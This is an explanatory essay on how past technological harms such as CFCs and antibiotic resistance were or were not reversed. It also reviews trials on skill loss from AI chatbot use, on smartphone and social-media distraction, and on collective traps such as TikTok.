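Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases that could burn or poison a family if they leaked, while CFCs did neither. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. CFCs were safe indoors because they are stable, but that stability also lets them reach the stratosphere intact. Sunlight there breaks them down and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light.

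In 1974, more than four decades after CFCs were invented, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that they would damage the ozone layer. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, argued for years that the evidence did not justify strict limits. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. DuPont began to support international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and DuPont promised the next year to stop making them.

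Most of the harm that scientists have calculated from ozone-depleting chemicals is harm that the Montreal Protocol prevented. Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of these chemicals had kept growing. By 2065, that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone. Another team estimated that by 2030 the treaty will be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year. Countries have ended about 99 percent of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

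Success also depended on luck. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, observed that manufacturers could have built their products around bromine instead of chlorine. Atom for atom, bromine destroys far more ozone, and he thought the world might then have faced a catastrophic ozone hole in every season by the 1970s, before scientists knew what to look for. This is perhaps the best historical support for the idea that a harmless-looking invention could threaten a whole civilisation. Many of the substitutes manufacturers later adopted are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments extended the treaty to reduce those too.

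### Antibiotics

Antibiotics cure infections that used to kill healthy people, and they make surgery and chemotherapy much safer. But every course kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves any resistant ones to multiply. This would happen even if doctors prescribed perfectly, though careless prescribing speeds it up.

Warnings about penicillin resistance came early. In 1940, before the drug was widely available, researchers described an enzyme that destroys it, and Alexander Fleming, who had discovered penicillin, spoke publicly about resistance in 1945. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus samples that resisted penicillin rose from 14 percent in 1946 to 59 percent in 1948.

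The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimated that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, meaning that these people would have survived if the drugs had worked. Another 3.57 million people died with resistant infections that may or may not have caused their deaths. The project expects resistance to directly cause about 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. According to *What could go wrong?*, a United Nations report lists resistance among ten hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe. The forecast burden is heavy and growing, but it is spread over 25 years, and health systems might survive it.

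Farmers gave antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed restrictions, but farming and drug companies opposed them, Congress intervened, and the practice remained legal until 2017. The European Union banned it in 2006. European sales of antibiotics for farm animals fell by about half between 2011 and 2022, so farmers can use much less without giving the drugs up. The trend is worse in human medicine. The World Health Organization reported in 2025 that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to antibiotics.

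New drugs are only a temporary substitute, because bacteria become resistant to them too. Doctors sensibly save a new antibiotic for patients no other drug can cure, so its maker sells little of it. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy ten months later.

### What made reversal possible

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
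| From first sale to strong evidence of harm | About 56 years | About 55 years | Almost none |
| What researchers could measure | Lead in blood and teeth | Ozone overhead | Resistant bacteria, deaths |
| Substitute | Unleaded fuel | Other refrigerants and propellants | None that lasts |
| Who had to change | A few producers, oil refiners | A few dozen producers | Drug makers, doctors, patients and farmers everywhere |
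| Extent of reversal | Almost complete for cars | Almost complete | Partial on farms, little in medicine |

Measuring the harm was necessary but not enough to stop it. Nobody could refute Kehoe until researchers had tested blood, teeth and ancient ice, and the Antarctic readings made the ozone problem hard to deny. But doctors have been able to measure antibiotic resistance from the start, and it has kept growing. In the two successes, lead and ozone, substitutes let people keep driving and refrigerating food with little change to their habits, and governments could concentrate on a small number of companies.

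Even when a substitute existed and few companies made the harmful product, action could be slow. Refiners in the 1920s could have reduced engine knocking with alcohol, but lead remained in use for decades, and carmakers stopped supporting it only when it threatened their catalytic converters. DuPont changed its position on CFCs when it could expect to profit from the alternatives. These examples suggest that reversal becomes much easier once some powerful companies gain from it. Three cases cannot establish a rule, especially when people remember two of them because the harm was discovered and stopped. The comparison also cannot include products whose damage nobody has measured.

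By these standards, dependence would be harder to reverse than lead or CFC pollution. Unused skills and missing fallbacks can't be detected in blood or the atmosphere, as lead and CFCs could, and the obvious substitute for a new system is often the old one, which people have scrapped. Restoring a lost skill also means training people to do something they have no daily reason to do, whereas banning a chemical only changed what a few factories made. Coordination failures are hard to reverse because millions of users have to change together, as they do with antibiotics.

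## Controlled experiments on dependence

Researchers can test whether people have lost a skill by taking a tool away and measuring how well they manage without it. Several teams have recently done this with AI chatbots, which are inexpensive to provide and easy to withdraw. Their trials test the first step of the argument about dependence, that people who use a helpful tool become less able to do the work themselves.

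### What a dependence experiment measures

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is a poor test of AI's effects. For example, pupils who struggle with mathematics may turn to a chatbot more often, and they would do badly in an exam with or without it. A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so the groups start out alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, including things the researchers didn't measure. If their later results differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is the likely cause. This reasoning fails if one group loses more people than the other, whether they drop out or the researchers exclude them, because the remaining groups may no longer be alike.

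Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the work people produce with a tool from K, their ability without it. If K₀ is that ability before a period of use and K₁ is the ability afterwards, then

effect of the tool = average (K₁ − K₀) with the tool − average (K₁ − K₀) without it

The second term matters because people usually improve with practice. Suppose pupils who use a chatbot go from 50 marks to 55, while pupils who work alone go from 50 to 65. Nobody has lost any skill, but the chatbot users finish 10 marks lower than they would have working alone. This is missed learning rather than deskilling, and it is what most of these trials measure. The evidence that doctors lose skills they already had is observational. In the long run, missed learning could matter just as much as deskilling, because skilled workers retire and have to be replaced.

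### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so anyone who asked for an answer immediately got the right one. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

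The AI group solved 57 percent of the last three problems and the control group 74 percent. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20 percent against 11 percent. But these figures cover only the 305 people who remained after a flawed selection. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, because they wanted people who could do basic fractions. This removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group, where someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying GPT-5's answers. The AI group therefore kept people with weak fraction skills who would have been excluded from the control group.

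That flaw could explain most of the gap. A filter that worked equally well in both groups would have removed about 50 people from the AI group, so about 44 too many remained. If those 44 solved a fifth of the final problems (a guess) and everyone else did as well as the controls, the AI group would have averaged 61 percent even if the AI did no harm.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and fixed it in a second trial with 667 new people. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded the 41 people in each group who solved none of them or failed the attention check, which left 585. The controls also had a sidebar with worked solutions they had already seen, so both groups lost something from the screen before the test. The AI group solved 71 percent of the test problems and the controls 77 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that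 large in about one trial in 50. The AI group skipped 10 percent of the problems and the controls 7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. This trial, the paper's largest and best designed, does not establish that AI users as a whole persist less, although the paper's title says that AI reduces persistence.

A third trial, with 168 people, used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college entrance test. After five questions with GPT-5, the AI group got 76 percent of three further questions right, compared with 89 percent for the controls. In this trial the AI group did give up more often, on 8 percent of questions compared with 1 percent.

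In the second fractions trial, people also reported how they had used the AI.

| Use of GPT-5 | People | Test problems solved | Change from the first three problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 points |
| None | 37 | 89% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | +1 point |

The losses were concentrated among people who asked the AI for answers. Liu and colleagues warn that this pattern may not be causal, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who ignored it worked alone, just as the controls did, yet scored 12 points higher than the controls, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Those who asked for answers may have been less able or less determined. The groups did not differ significantly on the first three problems, but three easy problems are a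 coarse measure of ability. Nobody's pay depended on the number of right answers either, so some people may have lost interest rather than ability when the AI was removed.

### A semester of school mathematics with GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised, then sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Marks in the trial counted towards their grades. Some classes practised with their textbooks and notes, some with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and others with a tutor version of GPT-4. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes, and it gave hints instead of answers. The school fills its ordinary classes at random, so the comparison between classes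 is fair.

Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17 percent worse in the exam. The exam was hard, and they scored about 27 marks out of 100 instead of 32. The tutor version's safeguards removed most of the harm. Pupils who used it did 127 percent better in practice than pupils without AI, but about the same in the exam.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines why the plain chatbot's users did worse in the exam. The researchers repeatedly sent the chatbot the pupils' most common message, a request for the answer, and it was right only 51 percent of the time. Bastani and colleagues mainly blame copying rather than these errors, because the chatbot's users did not fall clearly further behind in the exam on problems where it tended to reason badly. These users did not think they had learned less, and people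 are unlikely to correct a loss they haven't noticed. Pupils with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam, although they had not.

### Programmers and business students

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers, most with years of experience but all new to Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half of the group had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percent of the marks, although the paper gives the figure as 17 percent. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant.

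The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what was wrong, while the typical AI user ran into one. People also need to be able to debug to check code that an AI system has written. As in the fractions trial, people who asked for explanations did much better than people who handed the work over, but each of these groups had two to seven members.

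Only one of the trials that found harm waited weeks before testing. Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, assigned 120 business students to learn about AI either with ChatGPT or by traditional study. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5 percent right and the others 68.5 percent. The reported statistics imply that only about 85 of the 120 took the test, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests*, notes that tools like ChatGPT can speed up initial learning. If the ChatGPT group studied for less time, that could explain part of the difference, and those students would have gained time for other things.

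### Trials in which AI improved unaided skill

The clearest contrary result comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 210 students at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT (GPT-4o). On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 6.3 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.7 points ahead, though the evidence for this lead is weaker.

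Contractor and Reyes estimate that 40 percent of the first gain came from cheating, since students who had used AI were also more likely to break the rules in the test. But the trial shows that a plain chatbot need not harm learning. These students mostly asked it to explain concepts, and each right answer in the test earned them a ticket in a cash lottery. The minority who mainly had it draft text wrote better essays that day, but the improvement was gone a week later.

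AI has also raised unaided skill where it coached people and left the work to them. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them, and most of the measured skills improved greatly. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which scores rose 17 percent with mathematics hints written by ChatGPT and 1.85 percent with no help. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* reports that students using a tutor that gave away only one step at a time learned more in less time than they did in an active class with a teacher, which is a demanding comparison. A redesigned tutor in *AI Cosmos* (2026) produced more immediate learning than a plain AI assistant, but that result doesn't show how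 people would have done without AI.

The pattern suggests that people learn when they do the thinking themselves and miss out on learning when the AI does it for them. Fan considers this a strong candidate explanation, but one that nobody has yet established. Trials have randomly assigned people to different tools, but none has controlled whether people do the thinking themselves, since a person can copy from a tutor or think hard about a ready-made answer.

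### How large the effect is

The trials used different tests, so the table gives their results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. An effect of −0.2 means the average AI user scored the same as someone ranked 42nd from the bottom among 100 people who never had the tool.

| Task | AI model | People tested | Delay before the test | Effect on unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
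| Programming library | GPT-4o | 52 | None | −0.74 |
| Business students' AI topics | ChatGPT | About 85 | 45 days | −0.68 |
| Reading questions | GPT-5 | 168 | None | −0.42 |
| Unfamiliar topic and essay | GPT-4o | 204 | One week | +0.20 |
| Fractions, second trial | GPT-5 | 585 | None | −0.20 |
| School mathematics, plain chatbot | GPT-4 | Nearly 1,000, in three groups | None | −0.19 |

Among the trials that found harm, the larger ones found less of it. This may be because the tasks differ, or because small trials exaggerate effects. A trial needs about 400 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. With 26 in each group, it can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.8, so when a small trial finds an effect, its estimate is likely to be too high. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21 percent were large enough by minimum standards. A loss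 of about 0.2 standard deviations is therefore the better estimate of the effect of a plain, answer-giving chatbot over a short period of study, though it depends on how people use the chatbot.

All of these models are now old. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pooled many studies, found no significant difference between ChatGPT versions, but it discusses only 3.5 and 4, which are far weaker than current systems. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and can do more of the work. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when agents write whole programs with little human involvement, but their trial did not test this.

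### From a lesson to a society

Even a large loss of skill does no harm until the tool fails or makes a mistake that only a skilled person would notice. The calculator is the usual counterexample to worries about dependence, because many adults would struggle to do long division on paper and no society has collapsed as a result.

Liu and colleagues reply that some skills are needed to learn others, so a child who never masters fractions cannot go on to algebra. This is plausible, but their participants were adults who had already learned fractions, and the trials did not test what they could learn next. Fan points out that earlier machines took over routine mental work, and schools responded by teaching the harder work that machines couldn't do. AI can take over much of the harder work too. In a collection of 574,740 student conversations with an AI assistant, students most often delegated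 creating and analysing. The calculator may still be a good precedent if schools find something else worth teaching.

Calculators and chatbots differ most in how they fail. A broken calculator affects one person, but a chatbot shared by millions can fail for all of them at once, which is called common-mode failure. An AI model that runs on a person's own computer would be more like a calculator in this respect, at least in an outage. Chatbots can also make far more errors. The one in the Turkish school was wrong about half the time, while calculators almost never get a sum wrong. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, but people would get less practice at catching them. Pilots face a similar problem with autopilot, and Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration has advised them to limit their use of it so that they can still fly safely when it fails.

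Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure, because restoring a failed service takes a few very capable people. Suppose the job needs someone at least two standard deviations above the average, which is about 23 people in every 1,000. If everybody's skill fell by 0.2 standard deviations, only 14 in 1,000 would qualify, about two-fifths fewer. But the most capable people may be the least affected. At Middlebury, the benefit of AI faded within a week among students with low grades and grew among those with high grades. None of these trials is large enough to show the effect on the most capable people.

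The time people need to recover a skill also matters, but none of these trials measured relearning. Someone who missed 15 minutes of practice with fractions can probably make it up in about 15 minutes. A society would be in serious trouble only if relearning took longer than its supplies of food, fuel or medicine lasted.

### What a longer trial would need to measure

Shen and Tamkin want studies that follow new employees in a real company for months or years. Fan proposes to link people's records of AI use, with their consent, to separate tests of what they can do alone. The study would randomize whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an assessment of their own attempt, and the tests would come after a delay and include unfamiliar problems. The large datasets mostly lack such tests. However, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found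 signs of the same loss on a mathematics platform with millions of records, but without random assignment.

A trial relevant to collapse would also have to measure how many people catch errors planted in the AI's work, and how quickly people regain a skill once the tool is gone. Researchers should assign whole workplaces or schools, not individuals, and switch the tool off for everyone in some of them. A test of individuals would miss that one colleague who remembers the manual method may be enough to keep an office running. The knowledge-collapse models are a reason to also measure what the group passes on to newcomers.

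The hardest part would be keeping the control group from using AI. In an early pilot for the programming trial, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved this by moving to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens, which is practical for an hour but hardly for a year. Researchers could instead give everyone AI and vary only the kind of help it offers. That would be much easier to enforce, but it would not show how skilled people would have become without it.

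## Controlled experiments on distraction and collective traps

Researchers also study distraction with randomised trials, most of which measure how smartphones and social media affect people's attention, mood and knowledge of public affairs. Economists have run experiments on why so many people keep using a product they wish did not exist.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to install an app that would block internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online with a computer. About half were to start at once, and the others served as the control group for two weeks before taking their turn.

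Everyone took a five-minute attention test at the start, after two weeks and after four. They saw a series of pictures and had to press a key for each city but not for the occasional mountain. The average score of the group that started at once rose from 2.75 to 2.91, while the control group's fell from 2.85 to 2.81. The control group's average then rose to 3.00 during its own block. Castelo and colleagues compare the gain to being ten years younger. Well-being, on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.40 points with the block and 0.09 without it, and mental health also improved.

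The evidence for the attention result is weaker than "ten years younger" suggests. Only 244 people had usable scores from all three tests. Over the first two weeks, 59 percent of people in the block group improved, compared with 46 percent of the controls, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 16. The controls' later improvement makes chance a less likely explanation. But everybody knew what the study was about, and 83 percent were keen to use their phones less, so they may have tried harder on the test or rated their mood more favorably once the block was on. The paper also describes the effect on depression symptoms as larger than that of antidepressants. But drug trials subtract the improvement patients show on a placebo, and the paper makes no comparable adjustment.

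Most participants did not complete the two-week block. Only 266 set it up, and 119 kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Since most of these volunteers wanted to cut down, their difficulty suggests that wanting to be less distracted is often not enough, although some may have found the app a nuisance. In Texas McCombs' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, Adrian Ward, one of the researchers, suggests that workplaces could vote on whether to adopt a block. People may not need to give up their phones completely. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a one-week German trial in which people who used their phones for an hour less each day had stronger and more lasting gains than people who stopped altogether.

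### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest trials of this kind took place before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27 percent of each group $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the vote. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the trials measure the effect of five extra weeks away. Employees of Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research, but the academics had the final say over the analysis.

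People who left Facebook were worse at telling real recent news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. For example, fewer of them knew that undercover agents had foiled a militia's plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. They may also have become slightly better at rejecting false stories, such as the claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent, but this effect was too weak to be convincing given how many outcomes were tested. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* calls the experimental evidence on false beliefs mixed.

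The loss of news knowledge complicates the argument about distraction, because a product can use up people's attention and still be how they learn of a problem. The resident who watched videos instead of reading the notice about her local flood defences might never have heard of it without her phone.

Leaving either platform also reduced political participation, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online, but they were just as likely to vote. Their hostility towards the other party, their views on political issues and their trust in the election hardly changed.

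The effects on mood were small. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), people who left Facebook reported an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations in a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. By comparison, the average psychological intervention improves mood by about 0.27 standard deviations. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports a trial during the 2022 French election, pools several studies and puts the gain in well-being from leaving Facebook at 0.05. People who left Facebook in the French trial also knew less about the news.

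These trials are a weak test of what less distraction would do, because participants shifted most of the time they saved on Facebook, and all the time they saved on Instagram, to other phone apps. Blocking all mobile internet access removed many of these substitutes, which may partly explain why it had larger effects. The expectations of the volunteers in that trial may also have contributed.

### Changing what people see

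Researchers have also changed people's feeds, the streams of posts that a platform's software selects for each user, while they stayed on social media. They usually measure the effect on political hostility, because a divided public may find it harder to agree on what its problems are. They ask people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 to 100, then take the difference between the ratings for their own party and the other one.

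Several large trials found no effect on users' political attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users. The users saw less uncivil language and more posts from the other political side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably. Other teams replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, or removed posts that friends had reshared, and hostility didn't change either.

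Targeting hostile posts directly has worked somewhat better. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) describes a browser extension that reorders the political posts in a user's X feed before the user sees them. Seeing fewer hostile posts near the top for ten days warmed users' feelings toward the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

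*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X, in a study of 9,386 people that altered feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. It tested five changes to the feeds. One favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion or curiosity, and another also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added reliable news, or replaced some political posts with ones that would appeal to both parties or that defied party stereotypes. Taken together, the five changes narrowed the gap by 1.5 points, equal to about two and a half years of its long-term growth in the United States. People also came to trust others in general slightly more.

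People with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and about 20 seconds more on X. Well-being, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not change measurably. People whose feeds contained extra news did not know more about the news. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and if these were independent, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one passed the usual statistical threshold by luck. The result for hostility is more believable than that figure suggests because it agrees with Piccardi's. The true effect may also be larger, since the extension worked only on computers and most people use social media on their phones.

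The table gives the main effects in standard deviations.

| Change | People | Mood or well-being | Political knowledge | Hostility to the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook | 19,857 | +0.060 | −0.098 (recent news) | No clear change |
| Leaving Instagram | 15,585 | Perhaps +0.041 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Altered feeds on three platforms | 9,386 | No clear change | No clear change | −0.027 |

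These trials changed individual participants' experience while everyone around them carried on as before. If a whole country left Facebook, newspapers might regain readers and politicians might campaign differently, so the effects could be much larger than in the trials, or even the opposite.

### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

A person may want to leave a platform only if others leave too. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 1,000 US college students. A product is a collective trap for people who choose to use it but would prefer that nobody had it.

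The researchers used real money to measure what TikTok was worth to students, because simply asking them would invite careless answers. Each student accepted or rejected a series of sums for giving up the app for four weeks, until her answers had narrowed the lowest sum she would take to a $20 range. A computer then drew an offer at random. If the offer was above her price, she could be selected to give up the app and would be paid the full offer. If it was below, she kept the app and got nothing.

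Under this rule, a student does best by stating what the app is really worth to her. Suppose that is $50. If she claims $80 and the computer draws $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she claims $30 and it draws $40, she has to give up the app for $10 less than it is worth to her.

Bursztyn and colleagues asked current users how much money they would want for leaving the platform in three situations. In the first, the student would leave alone. In the second, the researchers would already have asked all the other participating students at her university to leave in exchange for payment. In the third, she would decide whether to shut the platform down for every participating student, including her, and the others would receive just enough money to compensate them. She could also offer to pay for the shutdown. Nonusers answered only the question about the shutdown.

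| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs when the others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would pay for a campus shutdown | $24 | $6 |
| What a nonuser would pay for a campus shutdown | $65 | $39 |
| What users and nonusers together would pay | $43 | $9 |
| Share of users who would pay something for a shutdown | 60% | 46% |

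The $43 is an average across users and nonusers for the same shutdown, and nonusers raise it because they made up nearly half of the TikTok sample. The Instagram result is much weaker. Only 25 nonusers answered, and the median user would have needed $10 to accept a shutdown, so a typical Instagram user in the study was not in a trap. Students who answered the same questions about map apps wanted to keep them, which suggests that the method does not make people reject every popular app.

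### Why nobody leaves alone

Ana is a hypothetical student whose dollar valuations match the averages for TikTok users. Her baseline is $0, when nobody at her college uses TikTok. If everyone there uses it, including her, she is at −$24, because she would pay $24 for a shutdown. If she alone quit, she would lose another $55, which would put her at −$79. If she were the only one using it, she would be at about +$39.

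| Ana's position | The others use TikTok | The others have left |
|---|---|---|
| Ana uses TikTok | −$24 | +$39 |
| Ana does not | −$79 | $0 |

Ana is better off with TikTok whatever the others do. If everyone has the same values as she does, everyone uses it and ends up at −$24, although they could all have had $0. Economists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise to leave together would probably not last, because each student could gain $39 by breaking it. It might last if everyone paid a $50 deposit and lost it on returning, since going back would then cost Ana $11 overall. The study's rules were similar. If the student who had chosen the shutdown went back to the app, she would lose her payment and the shutdown would end for everybody.

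The +$39 is the least certain figure in the example. The researchers asked students only to imagine that the others had been invited to leave, and the rest of the world would still be posting videos. If TikTok disappeared everywhere, students would have nothing to go back to, so a general shutdown might be easier to maintain than a campus pledge.

### How a trap differs from addiction and from network effects

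An addicted user wants to stop and can't, so a lock on her own phone might be all she needs. Ana has perfect self-control and needs the others to stop, so locking only her phone would leave her $55 worse off. Real people can have both problems. Among users who said they would prefer a world without the platform, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok said they stayed for fear of missing out, while 11 percent on Instagram and 33 percent on TikTok cited addiction.

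Ordinary network effects make a product more useful as more people join, as with a payment app that more and more shops accept. Bursztyn and colleagues separate these effects from a trap with a simple equation:

value of using it, given that others do = value compared with a world without it − value of being left out

For Ana, this is 55 = −24 − (−79). Economists usually assume that a person without the product is no worse off than before it existed, so being left out is worth zero. Then the other two values must be equal, and anyone who chooses to use a product benefits from its existence. A trap is possible only if being left out is worth less than zero, meaning that users harm people who don't use the product. As with resilience, some of the harm from a person's choice falls on others.

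This also gives companies a bad incentive. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out that a platform can win users by making life worse for people who do not use it. For example, X hides full threads from people without an account, and TikTok hides comments. A company that can do this does not need to make its product more tempting, which is what Yudkowsky worried competition would lead to. The researchers propose limits on such features. They also mention Nomo, a company that some of them founded to organise shared breaks from social media, which gives those founders a commercial interest in the idea.

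### How strong is the evidence for a trap?

The students were young, mostly female and partly self-selected. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in a shutdown study. Among the Instagram users who agreed, 57 percent preferred a world without the platform, compared with 39 percent of those who refused. The combined share for Instagram users who began the survey is roughly 47 percent, which is still large. Older people may care less about missing out and use the platforms more for information.

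The researchers had told students that a campus shutdown might follow if two-thirds of their university signed up, and they acknowledge that this came close to deception. Too few students signed up, and no shutdown took place. On average, students in the Instagram survey had put the chance of reaching two-thirds at 45 percent. They were therefore putting a price on something they had never experienced and were unsure would happen.

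Although 60 percent of TikTok users would have paid for a four-week shutdown, only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some of them apparently wanted a short break that other users would take too, which is a much weaker complaint than wishing the product had never existed. For Instagram the difference ran the other way, with 46 percent willing to pay for a shutdown and 57 percent preferring a world without the platform. TikTok therefore looks like the bigger trap on the first question, and Instagram on the second.

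People's stated reasons are not very consistent with the payment they want for leaving TikTok. The researchers asked users who preferred a world without TikTok how they would feel if they alone left. About a third mentioned missing out, but another third said it would not bother them, and 17 percent expected to benefit. Yet the average user wanted $55 to leave on their own.

The deactivation trials suggest that people may overestimate how much they would lose by leaving a platform while others stay. Participants left alone, or nearly so, and on average felt slightly better. In the weeks after the payments ended, they still spent 23 percent less time on Facebook, or 15 percent less on Instagram, than the control groups did. In the mobile-internet trial, the block improved well-being most among the people who worried most about missing out. If leaving is less painful than users expect, part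 of the trap is a mistake that a trial period could correct. However, mood is only part of what people value, and someone can feel calmer without Instagram and still mind not being invited to things. The people in the deactivation trials had also agreed to leave for $25 a week, so those with the most to lose probably never joined.

Even if the figures are exactly right, the harm they measure is far smaller than societal collapse. Ana loses $24 over four weeks, which is less than a dollar a day. Collective traps may also be common in societies that work well. In a separate survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44 percent of people who owned luxury brands preferred a world without them, and 91 percent of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release new models every other year instead of annually. Laws can also free people from a trap that nobody can escape on their own, which is one argument for banning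 phones in schools.

The experiment undermines the assumption that a popular product must be good for its users. If that assumption is wrong, growing use is not evidence that a technology is harmless, and dissatisfied users will not necessarily slow its spread. The result supports the claim that coordination failures can keep people on a course they dislike, but it doesn't show that the course leads anywhere dangerous.

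### From distracted people to failing institutions

No experiment has tested whether distraction among individuals makes an institution fail. The numbers in the earlier example of an overwhelmed government office were invented, and these trials provide no real figures to replace them. Castelo and colleagues measured how well people pressed a key in response to pictures of cities, not how many cases they resolved or warnings they missed.

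The effect on an institution could be much smaller or much larger than the effect on its members. Suppose three operators watch the same control panel and each misses one alarm in ten, independently of the others. All three miss the same alarm once in 1,000. If distraction raises each operator's miss rate to 12 percent, all three miss about 1.7 alarms in 1,000, which is still rare. If instead news makes all three look at their phones during one alarm in every hundred, they all miss about 11 in 1,000. Distraction matters most when it affects everyone at once, like a fault that disables every backup. Trials that treat people one at a time cannot detect this shared distraction.

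A trial of whole workplaces, like the one needed for dependence, could detect such effects. Some control rooms at emergency services and power companies could block mobile internet for a few months while others carried on as usual. Many of these organizations already hold drills, which would show how quickly each team noticed and repaired a fault.

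## Observational studies of skills, attention and public life

Technologies spread through whole professions and countries over years and leave records that researchers can study, though nobody has run a randomised trial on that scale. Hospital files, homework logs and chatbot transcripts show what happened to people doing real jobs and taking real exams, most of whom were not thinking about being studied. These records can also show habits that take years to form and so would not appear in an experiment lasting an afternoon.

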